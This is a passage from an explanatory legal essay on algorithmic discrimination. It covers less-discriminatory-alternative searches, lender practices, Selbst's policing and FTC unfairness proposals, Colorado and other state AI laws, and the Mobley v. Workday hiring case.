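These searches solve much of the technical problem for anyone who has the data, but the plaintiff still has to get the data and carry the burden of proof. The searches also don't correct biased ratings. Both teams treat the recorded outcome as correct, so if supervisors marked down group B, a fair model would score worse for disagreeing with them. Finding the fairest model that fits the supervisors' opinions would help group B, but that model might still be far from fair.

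Black, Koepke and colleagues would make the company search for a less discriminatory alternative, because a plaintiff usually lacks both the data and the money to do it. Developers already train and compare many models, and could check each one for disparate impact as they go. To establish a business necessity defence, an employer would have to show that it made a reasonable search before using the model. Black, Koepke and colleagues would also include this duty in new AI regulations.

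Some law supports them. *Lorillard* required employers to show that no acceptable alternative had a smaller racial impact, and several other appeals courts followed it. Under the Uniform Guidelines, employers who validate a test should also look into suitable alternatives. As late as 1993, an appeals court ruled against a pizza company whose ban on beards excluded many Black men with a skin condition that makes shaving painful. The court did so partly because the company had not shown that an exception for these men was unworkable.

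But the 1991 statute expressly puts the burden of proving an alternative on the plaintiff, and Black, Koepke and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet addressed a duty to search for less discriminatory algorithms. The Guidelines are some of their best support, and the EEOC is about to rescind them. Their proposal makes sense as policy because it gives the work to the people who can do it, but it is doubtful that courts will adopt it in employment cases.

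The present rule may even discourage employers from looking for alternatives, because an employer that searches and then keeps its old model has created evidence against itself. If it never searches, it has no alternative to refuse. Some scholars would hold companies liable for fairer models that they considered and rejected. Laufer and colleagues warn against this because companies searching in good faith routinely reject such models. In their tests on the income records, the model that looked fairest during the search was also the fairest on new data 73% of the time for one type of model, but only 30% to 37% of the time for another.

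### What lenders do

For years, lenders have had something like a duty to search for less discriminatory alternatives. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about this search. All the interviewees who worked at regulated lenders described a team responsible for preventing discrimination, and many said they looked for alternatives when a model had a disparate impact. Most used a simple method called drop-one analysis, in which they removed one fact about the applicant at a time and retrained the model. One engineer said this "doesn't work anymore" for complex models. A few firms built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best.

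Other firms would accept no loss of performance. One specialist complained that some modellers treated a change in the sixth decimal place as meaningful. Another pointed out that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% as conditions change before they retrain it. He or she asked why lenders could not tolerate the same loss to reduce a disparity. A plaintiff could ask an employer the same question, and the answer would be a better guide to how much accuracy matters than anything in the case law.

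Fear of disparate treatment claims also limited the searches. Many lenders do not let the people who build a model see data on race or sex, and some do not show them the results of the bias tests. One engineer described colleagues being told to change a model but not what was wrong with it. Executives could also overrule the fair lending team and accept the legal risk.

The interviewees said they searched for less discriminatory alternatives mainly because of regulators, who can examine a lender's models without waiting for a complaint. They worried less about lawsuits. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, the lender would not test its models for bias. The sample left out small lenders, and people tend to overstate how good their own compliance work is, but the interviewees had little reason to invent this motive. Employers face no such examinations, because the EEOC relies almost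 entirely on individual complaints. Lenders may not face them for much longer either, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed disparate impact liability from its main credit regulation since the interviews.

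## Where did Selbst take the argument after 2016, and what became of his remedies?

After 2016, Selbst looked for ways to pressure other users of AI as regulators had pressured lenders. He proposed that police departments study software in public before adopting it. Later he proposed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, act against companies that make or use biased AI.

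### Why a discrimination law would not fix police software

Some police departments use data mining to predict where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. The company PredPol forecast the locations of property crimes for cities including Los Angeles and Atlanta. Chicago's police kept a "heat list" of the people most likely to be involved in a shooting. In *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing*, Selbst (2018) notes that two rigorous evaluations, in Chicago and in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no benefit over traditional policing. His main concern is that the software learns from police records. If officers have patrolled Black neighbourhoods more heavily, they will have recorded more crime there, and the software will send them back.

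The Constitution offers little help. The equal protection clause requires a discriminatory purpose, and the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and stops, requires suspicion of a particular person. Selbst considers whether requiring individual suspicion could reduce bias indirectly. He imagines that the police suspect a woman of belonging to a gang because she wears a red jacket. A model that also uses her short hair, neighbourhood, late-night web browsing and credit score fits far fewer people, so a court is more likely to accept it. But her neighbourhood and credit score may both be proxies for race. Selbst concludes that adding facts is as likely to increase a disparity as to reduce it.

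He then supposes that a legislature passed a law like Title VII for the police. The department would show that its software predicts crime, and the case would depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. If 380 of the 400 people on the heat list were Black men, some of that disparity might come from biased records and some from real differences in who is involved in shootings, but nobody has unbiased records to separate the two.

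Selbst then supposes, to make the case easier for the plaintiff, that everyone somehow knew an unbiased list would contain 180 Black men, or 45%. The court would still have to find out why the other 200 were on it. The cause might be the arrest records, the way the department grouped crimes into categories, or a package of commercial data bought because it was the cheapest. The department had a respectable reason for each choice. Selbst thinks disparate impact law still depends on finding someone at fault, and since nobody is at fault here, the doctrine "will blame no one."

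Even the unbiased list would be controversial, because only about 33% of Chicago's population was Black. Supporters of anticlassification would accept the difference if it reflected real crime, while supporters of antisubordination would want to remove it. Policing also differs from hiring in that losing a job is plainly a harm, while people in a high-crime neighbourhood may want more police. Selbst points out that withholding officers from them because of race could itself be disparate treatment.

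Part of this argument looks weaker now, because later research on model multiplicity suggests that a plaintiff could offer a fairer model that performs equally well without finding out what was wrong with the old one. That would help plaintiffs less against police departments than against lenders. A lender eventually learns which borrowers repaid, but a police department would compare the models on recorded crime, which depends partly on where its officers went.

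### Algorithmic impact statements

Selbst's alternative comes from environmental law. Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before going ahead. Selbst would require a police department to produce an "algorithmic impact statement" before it adopts predictive software. The process would have four stages:

1. The department announces its plan, and the public comments on what it should study.
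2. The department publishes a draft that compares the reasonable alternatives, including using no software. For each one it explains the design choices and measures both accuracy and disparate impact. It also names the option it prefers and suggests ways to limit the harm.
3. The public comments again, and the department answers in the final statement.
4. Courts can reject a statement that skips steps or leaves out reasonable alternatives.

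The department would only have to state how large a disparity is under each option, not explain why it arises. This avoids the problem that defeats the hypothetical lawsuit. It also puts the work on the organisation that has the data, as Black, Koepke and colleagues later proposed for employers. Selbst wants the statement finished before the department spends any money, because officials who have already paid for a system will rarely decide against it. His example of limiting harm is Chicago's original plan to offer social services to people on the heat list. The police used the list for surveillance instead.

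Under the environmental law, an agency can publish bad findings about a project and then build it anyway, which is a well-known weakness. Selbst would let judges review the department's choice as well as its paperwork, but not very strictly, because there is no agreed standard of fairness and courts usually defer to the police. He admits that a department determined to discriminate could still do so. The statements would mainly show legislators how large the problem is so they could decide what to do next.

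He expected even less from private companies. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), he argued that only the company building a system has the knowledge to assess it, and that it will use its discretion to avoid liability and protect its profits. He therefore doubted that assessments would prevent much harm in the short term. He still supported them because the resulting documents could inform later policy and gradually change how engineers work. The lenders whose executives overruled their own fair lending teams fit his prediction quite well.

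Cities have since dropped some of the software without any such law. Chicago retired its list in 2019, and in 2020 Los Angeles stopped using PredPol and Santa Cruz banned predictive policing. The environmental model has also weakened. In 2025 the White House rescinded the regulations from which Selbst took his requirements, and the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies more deference when they review environmental statements.

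### Discrimination as an unfair business practice

The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. In *Unfair Artificial Intelligence*, Selbst and Barocas (2023) argue that discriminatory AI is often unfair in this sense, and that the FTC can reach cases that civil rights statutes cannot.

Unlike those statutes, the FTC's authority is not limited to particular areas of commerce. The Regulatory Review's *How the FTC Could Regulate Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024) gives Selbst and Barocas's example of a phone whose face recognition works less well for some demographic groups. The FTC can regulate the sale of that phone, as it can most commerce, even though nobody has refused the owner a job, a loan or a flat.

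The FTC can also reach more actors. Title VII covers employers, employment agencies and unions but, on Selbst and Barocas's reading, not vendors that sell hiring tests. Upturn (2022), a technology and civil rights group, similarly told the FTC that civil rights laws often do not cover all the companies that play a role in discrimination.

Selbst and Barocas also think the FTC could count damage to a group's social standing as an injury, and could act against practices that promote discrimination without being discriminatory themselves. For example, a vendor that sells a hiring model without testing it for bias has not rejected any applicants itself, but it has made biased rejections more likely.

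A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to cause consumers substantial injury, consumers must not reasonably be able to avoid the injury, and the injury must not be outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Suppose the phone fails to recognise its owner once in 100 attempts for group A and eight times in 100 for group B:

- **Injury.** Members of group B keep getting locked out of something they paid for. Each failure is minor, but the FTC can add up small harms to many people. Selbst and Barocas would also count the insult to the group. That is riskier, because the FTC's own 1980 policy statement says emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair.
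- **Avoidability.** A shopper cannot measure the phone's error rate for group B before buying it.
- **Benefits.** The manufacturer will point out that customers like unlocking their phones with a glance. Selbst and Barocas answer that the FTC should weigh the feature that causes the harm, not the whole phone, and ask whether the harm is necessary for the benefit. If better training data would fix the problem at a modest cost, the manufacturer should lose.

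The last condition resembles the search for a less discriminatory alternative, but an agency with investigative powers would do the searching. The Regulatory Review lists other advantages over private lawsuits. The FTC does not need to assemble a class of victims and only has to show that injury is likely. It can also make rules and bring cases before its own tribunal, neither of which the EEOC can do for private employers.

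For enforcement, Selbst and Barocas would copy the FTC's approach to data security. Over two decades, the FTC has published guidance and settled cases against companies with poor security, and other companies have read the settlements to learn what it expects. A company can violate the law by failing to take reasonable precautions, even if it did not intend a breach. Taking the same approach to AI would largely solve the problem from the policing article. The FTC would not need to trace a disparity to a blameworthy choice, because a company that never tested for disparities would already be at fault.

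Selbst has continued to study the companies that build AI. His 2024 curriculum vitae lists *Artificial Intelligence and the Discrimination Injury* as in progress. It also lists a paper with Barocas and two others that seems to have become *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), which is about when AI built for many purposes needs different rules from AI built for one.

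### What the FTC did

At first, the FTC moved in the direction Selbst and Barocas wanted. In December 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters without taking reasonable steps to prevent mistakes. Employees followed customers, searched them or called the police because of false matches. False matches were more likely in areas where the largest group of residents was Black or Asian than in areas where it was white. Rite Aid settled and agreed not to use the technology for security for five years.

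The Rite Aid case supports much of the 2023 article. The main federal law on discrimination in public places covers hotels, restaurants and theatres but generally not shops, so a wrongly accused customer had few other options under federal law. The FTC also treated the failure to test the system as the offence, as it does in data security. But it acted against Rite Aid and not the vendors that supplied the system, and because Rite Aid settled, no court decided whether biased AI is "unfair".

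A year later the FTC did act against a vendor. It accused IntelliVision of advertising its face recognition software as free of racial and gender bias without evidence to support the claim. The FTC based the case on deception, which requires a claim about the product, so a vendor that says nothing about bias would face little risk of a similar case.

Selbst and Barocas had expected business groups to argue in court that unfairness does not include discrimination. Two FTC commissioners had already taken that position, against the agency, in a case about a group of car dealerships. In September 2023 a federal judge in Texas accepted the argument in a case against the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose statute defines unfairness in much the same way as the FTC's. The judge held that Congress would have to clearly grant such a broad power.

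The FTC's new leadership gave up disparate impact cases before a court could rule on the agency's powers. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, goes further and tries to use the FTC Act against state laws on AI bias. It tells the FTC to explain when a state law that makes companies alter an AI model's "truthful outputs" conflicts with the federal ban on deception. Selbst and Barocas wanted the FTC to make companies correct biased models, but the order suggests that some corrections are deceptive.

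The FTC Act has not changed, and these events do not show that Selbst and Barocas misread it, but they do show the risk of relying on an agency to enforce it. People can sue under civil rights statutes when the government stops enforcing them, but they cannot sue under the FTC Act, so the phone's owner now has no federal remedy for bias as such.

### Duties under state law

The executive order criticises Colorado by name. The state's 2024 AI law came closer than any other state's to the approach Selbst favours. As enacted, it required developers of systems used for important decisions to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" and to inform their customers about the risks. The customers had to carry out impact assessments. Only the state attorney general could enforce the law. The legislature postponed it in 2025, and it had not yet taken effect when the president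 criticised it. Colorado's legislators evidently believed that existing law left a gap, which supports Selbst's diagnosis, but the delay suggests that such a gap is politically hard to close.

Other rules put the responsibility on employers. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Such rules may make employers demand better products, but they put no direct duty on vendors.

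In California, discrimination law itself covers some vendors. In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), job applicants sued a company that did medical screenings for employers. The state's supreme court held that a business acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable under California's employment discrimination law if it has at least five employees. Regulations that took effect in October 2025 make clear that an agent's work can include screening applicants with automated systems.

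### The case against Workday

The most direct challenge to Selbst's view of vendors is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's hiring software and got none of them. He sued Workday instead of the employers.

Title VII counts "any agent" of an employer as an employer, and the federal age and disability discrimination laws use similar wording. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had delegated to it the traditional work of rejecting some applicants and recommending others. She wrote that treating software differently from human decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era." The law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) attributes the ruling partly to a wish to avoid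 liability loopholes. Lin dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated intentionally and that it was an employment agency. The EEOC had backed Mobley, citing guidance that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people over 40 had to opt into. Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* explains that Lin did so mainly because Mobley had alleged a single policy affecting everyone, namely the use of Workday's recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants.

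Workday then argued that the age statute does not protect job applicants from disparate impact at all. Two federal appeals courts have held this, as HR Dive notes, but neither covers California. Lin ruled against Workday. In June 2026 she kept the claims under California law in the case, and in July, according to Law360, she refused to let Workday appeal the age question immediately.

The parties now dispute whether the applicants can sue as a group. The applicants have asked for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings. Workday says the three features at issue came from two companies that trained them on different data, and that each customer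 decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the collective.

*Mobley* weakens the claim that employment law doesn't reach vendors, but so far it rests on one trial judge's rulings. No court has found that Workday's software has a disparate impact, and no appeals court has reviewed the agency theory in this case. The theory also depends on an employer delegating part of its hiring. It would be hard to apply to a company that supplied the vendor with a general-purpose language model, because no employer delegated any decisions to that company.

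Workday's defence also illustrates a gap that would remain. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge." An employer can say that it bought a finished product and could not repair it. If courts accept both answers, the applicant cannot successfully sue either one. Even if they reject Workday's answer, it is unclear how business necessity would apply to a vendor. Under the statute, the test is whether a practice is related to "the position in question," and Workday's customers used the software for thousands of different openings.

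The fight over certification supports Selbst and Barocas's narrower point that the FTC has an advantage because it does not need a class. After nearly four years, the applicants in *Mobley* still do not know whether they can go to trial together, and the hearing is set for March 9, 2027. Few of them could afford to analyse Workday's models on their own.
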